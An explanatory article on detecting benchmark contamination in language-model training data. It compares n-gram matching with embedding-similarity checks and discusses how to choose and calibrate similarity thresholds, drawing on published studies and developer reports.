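# Semantic-similarity checks for benchmark contamination, and how to separate reasoning gains from leaked knowledge

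## What is benchmark contamination, and what does text matching miss?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure and compare language models. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, and HumanEval has 164 short pieces of code for a model to complete. The score matters as an estimate of how the model would do on new questions of the same kind. Benchmark contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions, answers or near-equivalents in the training data, which makes the score a poor estimate. Decontamination means finding and removing the training items that overlap with a benchmark.

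Contamination is a particular problem when a developer trains an existing model further and its score rises. The same gain could come from better reasoning or from learning the test's content, whether in the original words or different ones. Most developers try to rule out the second explanation by comparing strings of text, which detects only content that has kept most of its original wording.

### How test content enters training

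Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the full recipe for four models trained on the same 22 trillion tokens, more text than anyone could read. The team names three ways benchmark items can get into this text: web pages that quote them, synthetic text built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test questions.

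The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on requests paired with good responses. Increasingly, a stronger teacher model writes the problems, the solutions or both, and the student model trains on them, which is called distillation. A teacher that has memorised a benchmark can reproduce its questions in new wording without anyone intending it. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model, contained reworded versions of 21 HumanEval problems.

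In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems, an automatic check passes or fails the final answer, and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. Test content can enter through the training problems, because most benchmarks consist of problems with checkable answers. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3, a model whose training data is all public, contained at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set verbatim. ZebraLogic is a collection of logic puzzles, and the Olmo team reports scores on it. The team has since fixed the error.

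Deleting benchmark questions from the training data may not remove all contamination. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists solution fragments, discussion records and distilled samples among the material that can remain and still point towards the right answer.

### From a copy to a shared topic

An invented test question shows how far a training item can drift from the original and still give it away:

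*A baker makes 48 rolls each morning, sells three quarters of them before noon, and gives the rest to a shelter. How many rolls does the shelter receive?*

| Relation to the test question | Training item | Longest shared run of words |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | The same 28 words on a homework site | 28 |
| Paraphrase | Every morning a baker bakes 48 rolls. Three quarters of them are gone by noon, and a shelter gets what is left. How many rolls go to the shelter? | 4 |
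| Translation | Un boulanger fait 48 petits pains chaque matin, en vend les trois quarts avant midi et donne le reste à un refuge. Combien de petits pains le refuge reçoit-il ? | 1 |
| New names and numbers | A florist cuts 60 tulips each day, sells two thirds of them before lunch and gives the rest to a hospital. How many tulips does the hospital receive? | 6 |
| Same algorithm, different story | A tank holds 200 litres. A pump draws off 65% of the water. How much is left? | 1 |
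| Shared topic only | A news item on bakeries that donate unsold bread to shelters | 1 |

The right-hand column is all that a text matcher has to work with, and it puts the French translation level with the news item.

Spiesberger and colleagues define a semantic duplicate as a training item that is worded differently from a test item, but that teaches enough to solve it. The tank problem meets this definition, but the news item doesn't. Other researchers have been less sure about the lower rows. Yang and colleagues found pairs of training and test questions in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, that differ only in names and numbers, and they left open whether such pairs count as contamination. It is fair to say that a pupil who practises on florist problems and then solves the baker problem has learned some arithmetic. The worry is that the pupil has learned little beyond this one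 pattern, while the score is taken as a measure of general mathematical ability.

The invented cases have real counterparts. One task in MBPP, a benchmark of entry-level Python exercises, is to sort a dictionary by value. Spiesberger and colleagues found the solution in Olmo 3's pretraining data as two lines of code under a comment in Chinese. Another MBPP task asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers, which the same running-total algorithm solves. Spiesberger and colleagues also sorted 1,150 duplicates of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces and 1,200 duplicates of MBPP tasks by type. Duplicates with an identical algorithm but a different problem statement were the largest group in both sets, at 63.2% for CodeForces and 42.9% for MBPP.

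### How text matching works

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. To check for shared 13-grams, a program first converts the texts to lowercase and removes punctuation, then splits each test question into all its overlapping 13-word runs. The baker question has 28 words and so yields 16 runs: words 1 to 13, words 2 to 14, and so on to words 16 to 28. The program stores these runs in an index, then checks every 13-word run in each training document against it. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), a project on synthetic textbooks, applies the strictest rule, which flags a document after a single match.

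The homework site's copy produces 16 hits. The paraphrase has 29 words, and therefore 17 windows, but produces no hits because the longest run of words it shares with the original is "three quarters of them". A five-word window would miss it too. Character matching fails for the same reason. GPT-4's developers counted a shared string of 50 characters as contamination, and the longest string shared by the two versions of the baker question is under 30 characters.

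Text matching can also miss short questions. Yang and colleagues cite a test item from the mathematics benchmark MATH, "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?", which appears in the same benchmark's training set as "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?". The test item is only nine words long, so a plain 13-gram check on the question, which looks for shared runs of 13 words, would miss even an exact copy.

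Text matchers also raise false alarms. Yang and colleagues show two different group theory questions that both offer the options true–true, false–false, true–false and false–true, in that order. The options alone form a string of 12 tokens, which is enough to trigger a 10-gram check.

Developers have refined the basic method to deal with both errors, but all of these refinements still depend on shared wording. The K2 Team splits each test item into question, answer and any accompanying passage, looks for a shared run of eight tokens, and extends each match token by token. It then scores the overlap, giving rare runs more weight than common ones and requiring short items to match more closely than long ones, and deletes any document that scores 0.85 or higher. For Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Anthropic removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs from a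 test, documents with more than a 40% overlap in 20-grams with any evaluation, and documents carrying canary strings, which are arbitrary markers that test authors embed so that others can find and exclude the material.

### Training on paraphrases that pass the filter

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested whether training on paraphrases that pass such a filter affects scores. They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 reword each test question, and repeated the step whenever a detector flagged the result. The reworded questions kept the test's content but passed n-gram checks, and the researchers trained small open models on them.

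Llama 2 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters, rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU after 16 passes through the reworded questions. On GSM8K, the same model rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. CodeLlama 13B, a related model specialised for code, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, where GPT-4 scored 67.0%. Training on translated questions also raised scores, but by less. Llama 2 13B reached 80.9% on the English MMLU after training on a Chinese version, and CodeLlama 13B reached 48.2% on HumanEval's Python tasks after training on the same problems in C.

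The researchers then measured detection on three MMLU subjects, mixing 100 reworded pairs with 100 random ones. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of true duplicates that a method detects with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.5. The 10-gram check scored 0 in every subject, on both the English and Chinese rewordings.

The design favours a large effect. Each model trained repeatedly on only a reworded version of the test, whereas in a real corpus any paraphrase would sit among billions of other documents. The scores therefore show how much contamination can raise a benchmark result, but not how much it has raised any commercial model's published score.

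### Published filters on duplicates that nobody planted

In 2026 Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates of CodeForces and MBPP items, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to find candidates and a language model to judge them. They then reproduced several developers' published decontamination procedures, added some standard baselines, and counted how many of the confirmed duplicates each would have removed.

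| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared 50-character string | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared 13-gram | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash (document fingerprints) with 13-grams | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings, threshold 0.8 | not run | 0.20% |
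| All combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The gap between the columns probably comes from question length. A CodeForces problem is a page of text with input limits and formatting rules that a rewriter usually leaves unchanged, while an MBPP task is often a single sentence.

These figures would look better on raw data and under a narrower definition of a duplicate. The Olmo team had already run its own filter, which presumably removed the easiest matches before the search began, and many of the pairs share only an algorithm, which text matchers aren't meant to detect. But the shared-algorithm pairs don't explain all the misses. Near-verbatim restatements and plain same-language paraphrases made up 25.2% of the CodeForces duplicates and 21.5% of the MBPP duplicates in the classified samples. Even if every pair the combined filters removed belonged to these two groups, the filters would still have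 missed more than half of such pairs on CodeForces and nearly all of them on MBPP.

Anthropic had this problem with its own model, Claude Opus 4.5. On a question from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model made an error and arrived at the fraction 27903/32768. The question asked for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which would have been 60671. The model instead wrote 237, the correct answer, which did not follow from its working. Anthropic investigated and found that rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers had remained in the training data despite all three of its filters.

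### What developers disclose

Spiesberger and colleagues also surveyed the contamination checks that developers describe for nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the developers name is lexical, meaning it compares wording. The n-grams range from 10 to 20 tokens, and developers don't agree on the right size. Google mentions a semantic check for Gemini 2.5 but gives no method.

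More recent reports from open projects acknowledge the limits of text matching. The K2 Team scanned its pretraining data, removed 88,625 documents for overlap with the benchmarks it reports on, and found that most of the matches were near-exact copies. It states that the scan will not find paraphrased or translated items. *Beyond Rephrasing* says the same of paraphrases in its own data. Translation is a particular concern for *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a training corpus produced by machine translation across 36 languages and released without decontamination. A benchmark question quoted in the English source can appear in dozens of translations that an English filter will not match.

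Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) still had a section on decontamination. The contents lists of the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 show no section of that name, and their passages on training data mention deduplication and classification only in general terms. Anthropic has also begun to look for contamination in the model's answers. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, a third-party summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a Claude-based auditor compares each of the model's fixes for SWE-bench, a test of software repair, with the reference solution and scores how likely the model is to have memorised it.

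*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's October report on two open models, shows the clearest change in data filtering. Its developers warn that post-training data from many synthetic sources can contain paraphrases and translations of test items that string matching misses. They therefore search for verbatim copies, measure embedding similarity, and have a language model judge the most likely matches. The 20,671 training samples they removed, about 0.09% of the post-training data, matched 1,808 questions in 22 of the 30 benchmarks checked.

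## How does an embedding-similarity check work?

An embedding model gives similar lists of numbers, or embeddings, to texts with similar meanings. To look for contamination, a developer embeds the training items and the test questions, then compares the lists instead of the words. This detects many of the rewordings that n-gram checks miss. Yang and colleagues' embedding check reached F1 scores of 0.985 in both abstract algebra and sociology, and 0.805 in US history, on the same reworded MMLU questions where the 10-gram check had scored 0. But an embedding score measures how closely two texts are related overall, and closely related texts can still pose different problems.

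### From two texts to one score

The developer first chooses which text to compare. A training item usually has a prompt and a response, and a test item has a question and an answer. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* compares only the prompts with the questions, and acknowledges that this misses contamination through reused answers. When searching pretraining text, Spiesberger and colleagues embedded each MBPP task description and its solution separately. When searching chat-style data, they joined the two to match the format of a request followed by a response.

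The next step is to remove boilerplate, such as the instructions to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box that many datasets add to every problem. This shared wording makes unrelated problems look more alike than they are. Extra instructions can also hide a copied problem. The Nemotron 3.5 developers found tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, almost word for word inside training prompts that opened with directions for setting up a computer environment.

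The developer then cuts long texts into chunks, and the embedding model turns each chunk and each test question into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the two vectors position by position and adding up the results. The length of a, written ‖a‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

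Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model gave the baker question from the previous section the vector (2, 1, 2), its paraphrase (4, 4, 7), and the news item about bakeries (−2, 6, 3).

| Text | Vector | Length | Dot product with the test question | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test question | (2, 1, 2) | √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 | 4 + 1 + 4 = 9 | 9 / (3 × 3) = 1 |
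| Paraphrase | (4, 4, 7) | √(16 + 16 + 49) = 9 | 8 + 4 + 14 = 26 | 26 / (3 × 9) = 0.96 |
| News item | (−2, 6, 3) | √(4 + 36 + 9) = 7 | −4 + 6 + 6 = 8 | 8 / (3 × 7) = 0.38 |

The paraphrase's vector is three times as long as the question's, but this doesn't affect the cosine, which depends only on direction. Programs usually normalise the vectors first by dividing each one by its length. Every vector then has length 1, so the cosine equals the dot product.

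The program now has a similarity score for every pairing of a training chunk with a test question. To filter a training set, it can record each chunk's highest score against any test question. To count the test questions that have a duplicate, it can pass on the k most similar chunks for each question for inspection.

The number of closest matches inspected, k, can change the result a great deal. Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate for 28% of CodeForces problems when they inspected only the closest match, and for 77.5% when they inspected the closest 100. For the simpler MBPP tasks, the closest match was a duplicate in 90% of cases. Yang and colleagues inspected only the closest match when they found 21 reworded HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, so checking more matches might have turned up more.

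### What embedding models learn to place together

The meaning of a high score depends on how the developers trained the embedding model. Hugging Face's *all-mpnet-base-v2* model card describes an open model that produces vectors of 768 numbers. Its developers started from MPNet, a Microsoft language model, and trained it further on 1.17 billion pairs of related texts. At each step, they took a batch of pairs and computed the cosine similarity between each text and all its possible partners. They then adjusted the model so that the true partner would score higher than the others. This method, called contrastive training, places paraphrases close together.

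However, few of the 1.17 billion pairs are paraphrases. Reddit comments supply 62% of the pairs. Others link a paper's title to its abstract, or the title of a forum question to its full text. The largest set of duplicate questions, 77 million pairs from WikiAnswers, makes up less than 7% of the total. The model therefore learns to place texts close together if they might appear in the same conversation or article, whether or not they mean the same thing. The wrong partners in each batch are random texts, which the model can usually rule out by topic alone, so it rarely has to tell apart two bakery problems with different numbers.

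*Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) compared 60 embedding models on pairs of sentences with one small difference, such as a synonym, a typo or a negation, and traced the models' scores for negation to their training data. Models trained on questions paired with answers gave a sentence and its negation very high similarity, presumably because both can answer the same question. Models trained on sentence pairs that included contradictions gave them lower similarity. A typo lowered the score more than a synonym did, so the score also responds to surface form.

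Raw scores from different models are also hard to compare because two random sentences don't necessarily score near 0, so HEROS adjusts each model's results for its average score on 250,000 random pairs.

An embedding model's accuracy also depends on the language of the text. The model that did so well on English rewordings of MMLU failed on Chinese ones, where Yang and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.179, 0.020 and 0 in the three subjects. A multilingual model scored at least 0.939 on the same Chinese questions, but only 0.111 on English rewordings in US history, which means it missed most of them. Programming languages matter too. Embeddings from CodeLlama scored 0.903 on HumanEval problems reworded in Python, but 0.438 on versions in C, which is worse than the 0.5 from random guessing. A developer can't tell from a model's general reputation how well it will detect rewordings of a particular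 benchmark, and has to test it on known duplicates first.

### Long texts and buried questions

Every embedding model has a limit on input length. By default, all-mpnet-base-v2 ignores everything after the first 384 word pieces, or roughly 300 English words, and its developers trained it on inputs of at most 128 word pieces. In paulmoonraker's thread on the model's page, *max model size / max seq length*, a maintainer confirms the 384 limit and warns that raising it would probably give worse results. Other users in the thread report that their installations process up to 512 tokens. Two teams using the same model may therefore embed different amounts of the same document.

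A copied question that comes after the limit has no effect on the score. One that comes before it can still be missed, because all-mpnet-base-v2 embeds a text by averaging its token vectors, and a short passage changes the average of a long document only slightly.

Suppose a 280-word web page contains 252 words of bakery news, with the vector (−2, 6, 3), and an exact copy of the 28-word baker question, with the vector (2, 1, 2). The question makes up a tenth of the page, so the page's average vector is 0.9 × (−2, 6, 3) + 0.1 × (2, 1, 2) = (−1.6, 5.5, 2.9). Its cosine with the test question is 0.42. The news alone scored 0.38, so the exact copy added only 0.04. In a real model, each token's vector also depends on the words around it, so this calculation gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

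Chunking reduces the problem. The Nemotron 3.5 developers split both the training prompt and the test question into windows of 512 bytes, or about 90 words, and start a new window every 256 bytes. Because the windows overlap, any passage of up to 256 bytes fits entirely within at least one of them. The baker question is about 150 bytes long, so its window would also contain about 360 bytes of news, and the same averaging would give a score of about 0.52, compared with 1 for a window that held only the question.

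Smaller windows are therefore better at finding short questions, but they require more embeddings and can break a long problem into fragments that have little meaning on their own. Spiesberger and colleagues allowed chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens.

The program also has to combine the scores of a document's chunks. Suppose the web page yields ten chunks, one of which matches the question exactly and scores 1, while the other nine score 0.38. The maximum is 1, but the average is only 0.44, so averaging would hide the copy again. The Nemotron 3.5 developers keep the maximum. However, this makes long documents more likely to score high by accident, because they have more chunks.

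The Nemotron 3.5 developers also tested their full procedure on altered copies of benchmark questions, and it found every question they had hidden among other questions. This result can't be attributed to chunking alone, because the procedure also uses n-gram matching and a language model as judge.

### Where the score misleads

Changing a number can turn one problem into another while barely changing its embedding. For *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) built 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. One question asks who owns over 15% of a company. In the right answer, an investor has a 20% stake, and in the wrong one, the same investor has 5%. An embedding model passes if it rates the right answer as more similar to the question.

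Across 13 models and 18 ways of writing the numbers, accuracy averaged 54%, against 50% for guessing. On the basic version of the test, MPNet scored 51.5% and the much larger Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 53.7%. The best single result was 74.2%, on numbers such as 0.8. This test is harder than noticing that a number has changed, because a model must also place 20, for example, on the correct side of 15. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about contamination checks.

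*What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) provides more direct evidence from an audit of 16 public collections of mathematics problems for reinforcement learning. Two reviewers examined a sample of training problems that an automatic search had linked to benchmark questions, comparing each problem with every question it had matched. Removing every problem with a cosine similarity of 0.80 or more would have deleted 59 of the sampled problems, but the reviewers judged 52 of those to be different from the benchmark problems. These 52 used the same template with new numbers, covered a related topic, or had no real connection.

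It is debatable whether all 52 would have been wrongly removed, because a version with new numbers may well meet Spiesberger and colleagues' definition of a semantic duplicate. The embedding score is high whether or not the version meets that definition, so it can't settle the question.

Negation causes the same kind of error. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) used the model GTE-large to embed several sentences, including a reference answer and its negation. Only one sentence, the conclusion of a language model's response, scored closer to the reference answer than the negation did. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) found that sentence pairs with a negation or an antonym scored higher on average than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar. This held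 for every model compared, though the sample was too small for a test of statistical significance.

Developers can use different training data to help embedding models separate negated sentences from true paraphrases. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a version of all-mpnet-base-v2 with extra training for this purpose. In contamination checks, though, a high score for a negated question isn't always wrong, because a training item that denies a statement can give away the answer to a true-or-false question about it.

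Problems of the same type as a test item also score high. When Spiesberger and colleagues searched for ZebraLogic puzzles, most of the close matches that weren't exact copies were puzzles of the same type but far simpler than the test items. Yang and colleagues similarly found it hard to distinguish a reworded US history test question from other questions on the subject.

A developer can discover these false alarms by reading the flagged items. A missed duplicate is harder to notice because it never appears on the list. The tank problem from the previous section uses the same method as the baker question but has nothing to do with bakeries, so a score that depends heavily on topic could place it below the news item.

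The CodeForces search suggests that this happens often. For about half of the problems, the 100 closest matches included a duplicate, but the closest match was not a duplicate. The Nemotron 3.5 developers tested a related case by having a language model rewrite test questions in more general terms. Their full procedure recovered 73.6% of the rewritten Terminal-Bench tasks and 65.0% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It recovered 97.2% and 93.2% of the paraphrases, respectively. Some of the misses are excusable because the most general versions often lacked the detail needed to identify the original question.

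A model can also learn different things from texts with similar meanings. *OPTIMSYN* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied synthetic training data and estimated how much each item would help a model on a separate set of questions. It did this by comparing gradients, which describe how training on a text would change the model's parameters. Items close together in embedding space could differ substantially in their estimated effect, and closeness often failed to predict which datasets would improve the model's scores. The study was about data quality, not contamination, but its finding is a reason not to treat cosine similarity as a measure of how much a training item leaks about a benchmark.

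### Scale and cost

An embedding check on M training texts and N test questions requires M + N runs of the embedding model and M × N cosine calculations. The runs take most of the compute, because each one passes a text through a neural network, while a cosine takes only a few hundred or thousand multiplications. Xin's audit covers about 1.2 million distinct training problems and 1,949 test questions, which makes over two billion possible pairs but only about 1.2 million texts to embed. The audit also used a small embedding model, with 0.6 billion parameters.

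Spiesberger and colleagues worked on a far larger scale, using an embedding model with 8 billion parameters. Embedding 260 GB of text took about two days on eight NVIDIA H100 data-centre processors. They compared each test question with roughly 350 million texts, or about 164 billion comparisons for the 468 CodeForces problems alone.

A smaller embedding model costs less to run. *Pretrained Models*, a documentation page for the embedding library Sentence Transformers, reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is five times faster than all-mpnet-base-v2 and still offers good quality. Developers can also store the training vectors and reuse them, so they only need to embed the questions when they check a new benchmark. If they switch embedding models, however, they have to embed the whole corpus again, because vectors from different models aren't comparable.

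The size of the pretraining data remains the main obstacle. The 260 GB included all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only a 1% sample of its pretraining data. At the same speed, processing the full pretraining corpus would take the eight processors about 200 days. The *K2-Horizon* team scanned all of its training data, but used n-grams instead of embeddings.

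## What does a similarity threshold mean?

A similarity threshold is the cosine similarity to a test question above which a developer removes a training item or inspects it more closely. Published thresholds for text range from 0.55 to 0.9, but the lowest isn't necessarily the strictest, because a cosine of 0.7 can indicate a duplicate under one embedding model and an unrelated text under another. For any one model and benchmark, lowering the threshold misses fewer duplicates but raises more false alarms, and many developers publish their threshold without measuring either kind of error.

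### The same score under different models

With the toy vectors in the previous section, the baker question had a cosine of 0.96 with its paraphrase and 0.38 with the news item about bakeries. Suppose a second embedding model scales the same vectors to length 1 and then adds an entry to each that is always 1. The new entry adds 1 to every dot product and increases the length of every vector to √2, so a cosine of c becomes (c + 1)/2. The paraphrase now scores 0.98 and the news item 0.69.

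Both models rank the texts in the same order, but a threshold of 0.55 flags the news item only under the second model. The equivalent threshold for that model would be 0.775.

A shared specialist vocabulary can have a similar effect in real embedding models, though they have no such tidy extra entry. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) checked training data for a cybersecurity chat model and found that security texts score high against one another by default (*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*). They suspect that the embedding models had seen too little security text to learn fine distinctions. One of their matches above 0.75 pairs a test question about the security risk of comparing two strings with "==" with a related but different training question about how "==" differs from "===" in JavaScript.

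The vectors can also be simple word counts rather than the output of an embedding model. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) rewrote GSM8K questions with new stories and discarded any version whose word-count cosine with the original was above 0.85. By word counts, the baker question and its paraphrase have a cosine of only 0.73, so they would count as different texts at a cut-off of 0.85. The choice of vector can also change which rewrites rank closest to the originals. By word counts, GSM8K questions with swapped names and numbers tended to be closer to the originals than paraphrases were. When Singh and colleagues used sentence embeddings, the paraphrases were closest.

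### Precision, recall and a measured curve

Precision is the share of flagged items that are duplicates. Recall is the share of all duplicates that the threshold flags. Raising the threshold usually improves precision, because the remaining matches are closer, but it lowers recall or leaves it unchanged.

Measuring precision requires labeled pairs at different similarity scores. Spiesberger and colleagues labeled 128,408 pairs, each with one training text and one programming problem, embedded with llama-embed-nemotron-8B. They sampled the pairs from the 0.1% of training texts closest to each problem, had a language model judge whether each pair was a duplicate, and sorted the results into 30 bands by cosine similarity.

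Below a similarity of about 0.35, fewer than 1% of the pairs were duplicates. The rate climbed steeply between 0.4 and 0.7. Above 0.8 it reached 60–85%, but fluctuated because few pairs score that high. The true rates are probably somewhat higher, because the judge tended to miss duplicates in which the training problem was more general than the test problem. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a practical threshold of 0.5 to 0.6, where the rate is climbing steeply.

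The curve shows the precision within each band, which is not the precision of a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 also flags everything above 0.5, and most of those pairs lie only just above it. The following invented counts have roughly the shape of the measured curve:

| Cosine | Pairs | Duplicates | Duplicate rate in the band | Precision of a threshold at the band's lower end | Recall of that threshold |
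|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 100 | 75 | 75% | 75% | 4% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 900 | 450 | 50% | 53% | 26% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 9,000 | 900 | 10% | 14% | 71% |
| Below 0.5 | 990,000 | 575 | 0.06% | – | – |

A threshold of 0.8 has high precision but misses 96% of the duplicates. The lowest similarity band has a negligible duplicate rate, but it is so large that it contains more duplicates than the top two bands combined.

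The real data isn't enough to calculate recall. The judge only saw pairs with similarity scores in the top 0.1%, so the number of duplicates with lower scores is unknown.

### Why the suggested range doesn't carry over

The range of 0.5 to 0.6 applies to llama-embed-nemotron-8B. Another embedding model could shift or stretch the whole curve, as the extra entry did in the toy example. A threshold of 0.8 would be fairly strict about false alarms with llama-embed-nemotron-8B, but with the code-embedding model UniXcoder it removed hardly any MBPP duplicates in Spiesberger and colleagues' comparison of filters.

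The curve could also change even if the embedding model stayed the same. It comes from programming problems, and unrelated pairs of security texts or history questions may score higher than unrelated pairs of programming problems. The curve also depends on how duplicates are defined. A definition that excluded pairs sharing only an algorithm would lower it.

The number of duplicates in the corpus matters too. Suppose a developer had already deleted nine-tenths of the duplicates at every score. The remaining pairs would keep their cosines, but a pair at 0.55 would be much less likely to be a duplicate.

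### Thresholds in use

Developers have nevertheless published thresholds for many kinds of text. *D-COT* (2026), which trains small models on synthetic reasoning examples, has the lowest. At the high end, *DeepDistill* (Tian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used 0.9 to screen training questions against AIME 2024, and *From Amateur to Master* (Neema, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) used the same threshold to screen machine-written textbooks against MMLU.

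Two studies applied thresholds to related problems. To test whether a language model could fact-check a news claim from memory, *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared the evidence the model produced with the evidence in a professional fact-check. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) searched a large collection of figures from medical papers for test images.

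In the table below, a threshold is "calibrated" if the researchers measured something about its behaviour before choosing it, and "asserted" if they state the number without such evidence.

| Threshold | Embedding model | What is compared | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 (suggested) | llama-embed-nemotron-8B | Training texts and programming problems | Spiesberger and colleagues | Calibrated on pairs labelled by a language model |
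| 0.55 | all-mpnet-base-v2 | Synthetic reasoning examples and two benchmarks, GPQA and MMLU-Pro | *D-COT* | Asserted |
| 0.6 | Gemma-Emb-0.3B and Qwen3-Emb-0.6B | A model's evidence and a fact-checker's evidence | He and colleagues | Calibrated against human labels |
| 0.75 or 0.8, up to 0.95 | A Sentence Transformers model | Post-training data and security or general benchmarks | Weerawardhena and colleagues | Partly calibrated: raised after inspecting matches |
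| 0.85 | NV-Embed-v2 | Validation texts and test texts | Fan and colleagues | Asserted |
| 0.9 | bge-m3 | Training questions and AIME 2024 | Tian and colleagues | Asserted |
| 0.9 | – | Synthetic textbooks and MMLU | Neema and colleagues | Asserted |
| 0.982 and 0.985 | Two SigLIP image encoders | Medical test images and published figures | Xu and colleagues | Calibrated on matches within the corpus |

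The 0.55 threshold in *D-COT* is in the middle of the range that Spiesberger and colleagues suggest, but this is not evidence for it, because the embedding model and the texts are different.

A threshold stated without evidence may still be a good one, but a low count of flagged items then has two possible explanations. With a threshold of 0.85, Fan and colleagues report contamination scores of at most 0.009, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every benchmark they checked. Their data may be clean, or NV-Embed-v2 may give many paraphrases a score below 0.85.

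The upper limit of 0.95 in the security study is unusual. Weerawardhena and colleagues ignored closer matches, reasoning that exact matching would find them anyway. This works for verbatim copies, but exact matching could miss a close paraphrase that scores above 0.95. The limit also makes the embedding results misleading on their own. One training set contained exact copies of 33.4% of the questions in a security benchmark, but the embedding check flagged only 13.5%, presumably because many of the copies scored above the limit.

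### How to calibrate a threshold

The most direct way to choose a threshold is to label a sample by hand and try every threshold on it. He et al. had two annotators with training in journalism or fact-checking label 180 claims. The annotators agreed on 97.8% of them and settled the rest by discussion. The researchers then moved the threshold from 0 to 1 and compared the resulting labels with the human ones. For both embedding models, agreement was highest at a threshold of about 0.6, reaching 75.6% for Gemma and 82.2% for Qwen.

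Agreement with the annotators is a weak target, though. If a fifth of the claims were contaminated, a rule that flagged nothing would match the annotators' labels 80% of the time and have a recall of zero. He and colleagues also chose the threshold on the same 180 claims they used to report agreement, which tends to inflate the result slightly. Their 0.6 threshold applies to a score for the whole claim. To calculate it, they matched each piece of professional evidence with at most one piece of the model's evidence, then divided the total similarity by the number of professional pieces. A claim can therefore pass 0.6 with some very close matches and some poor ones.

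Random hand-labelling works less well when duplicates are rare. At a rate of 4 in 10,000, a random sample of 180 training items would most likely contain no duplicates. Developers can instead reword test questions, plant them in the training data, and count how many they recover at each threshold. Spiesberger and colleagues generated duplicates of benchmark items and compared cosine similarity with several measures of shared wording. In most cases, cosine similarity separated the duplicates better.

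Planting duplicates measures a threshold's recall only for the kind of duplicate planted. A threshold that finds every machine-written paraphrase may still miss problems that share only an algorithm with a benchmark question. Planted duplicates also don't measure precision unless the developer adds realistic clean items, including questions on the same subject.

A developer can also set the threshold from a null distribution, which is the scores of items that are presumably not duplicates. Xu and colleagues sampled 5,000 images from their collection of 1.85 million medical figures and found each one's nearest neighbour among the rest. They measured closeness by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and set the threshold at the 1st percentile of these distances. This was 0.0180 for one image encoder and 0.0154 for the other. They treated a test image as suspect if the distance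 to its nearest neighbour in the collection was below the threshold.

If the test images resembled the collection in general and contained no copies, each encoder would flag about 1% of them by chance. The stricter encoder flagged 0.9% of the images in the VQA-RAD benchmark, as expected, and neither encoder flagged any of 2,000 paintings. In SLAKE-En, another benchmark of questions about medical images, one encoder flagged 19.8% of the images and the other 4.2%, even though both were calibrated to the same 1% rate.

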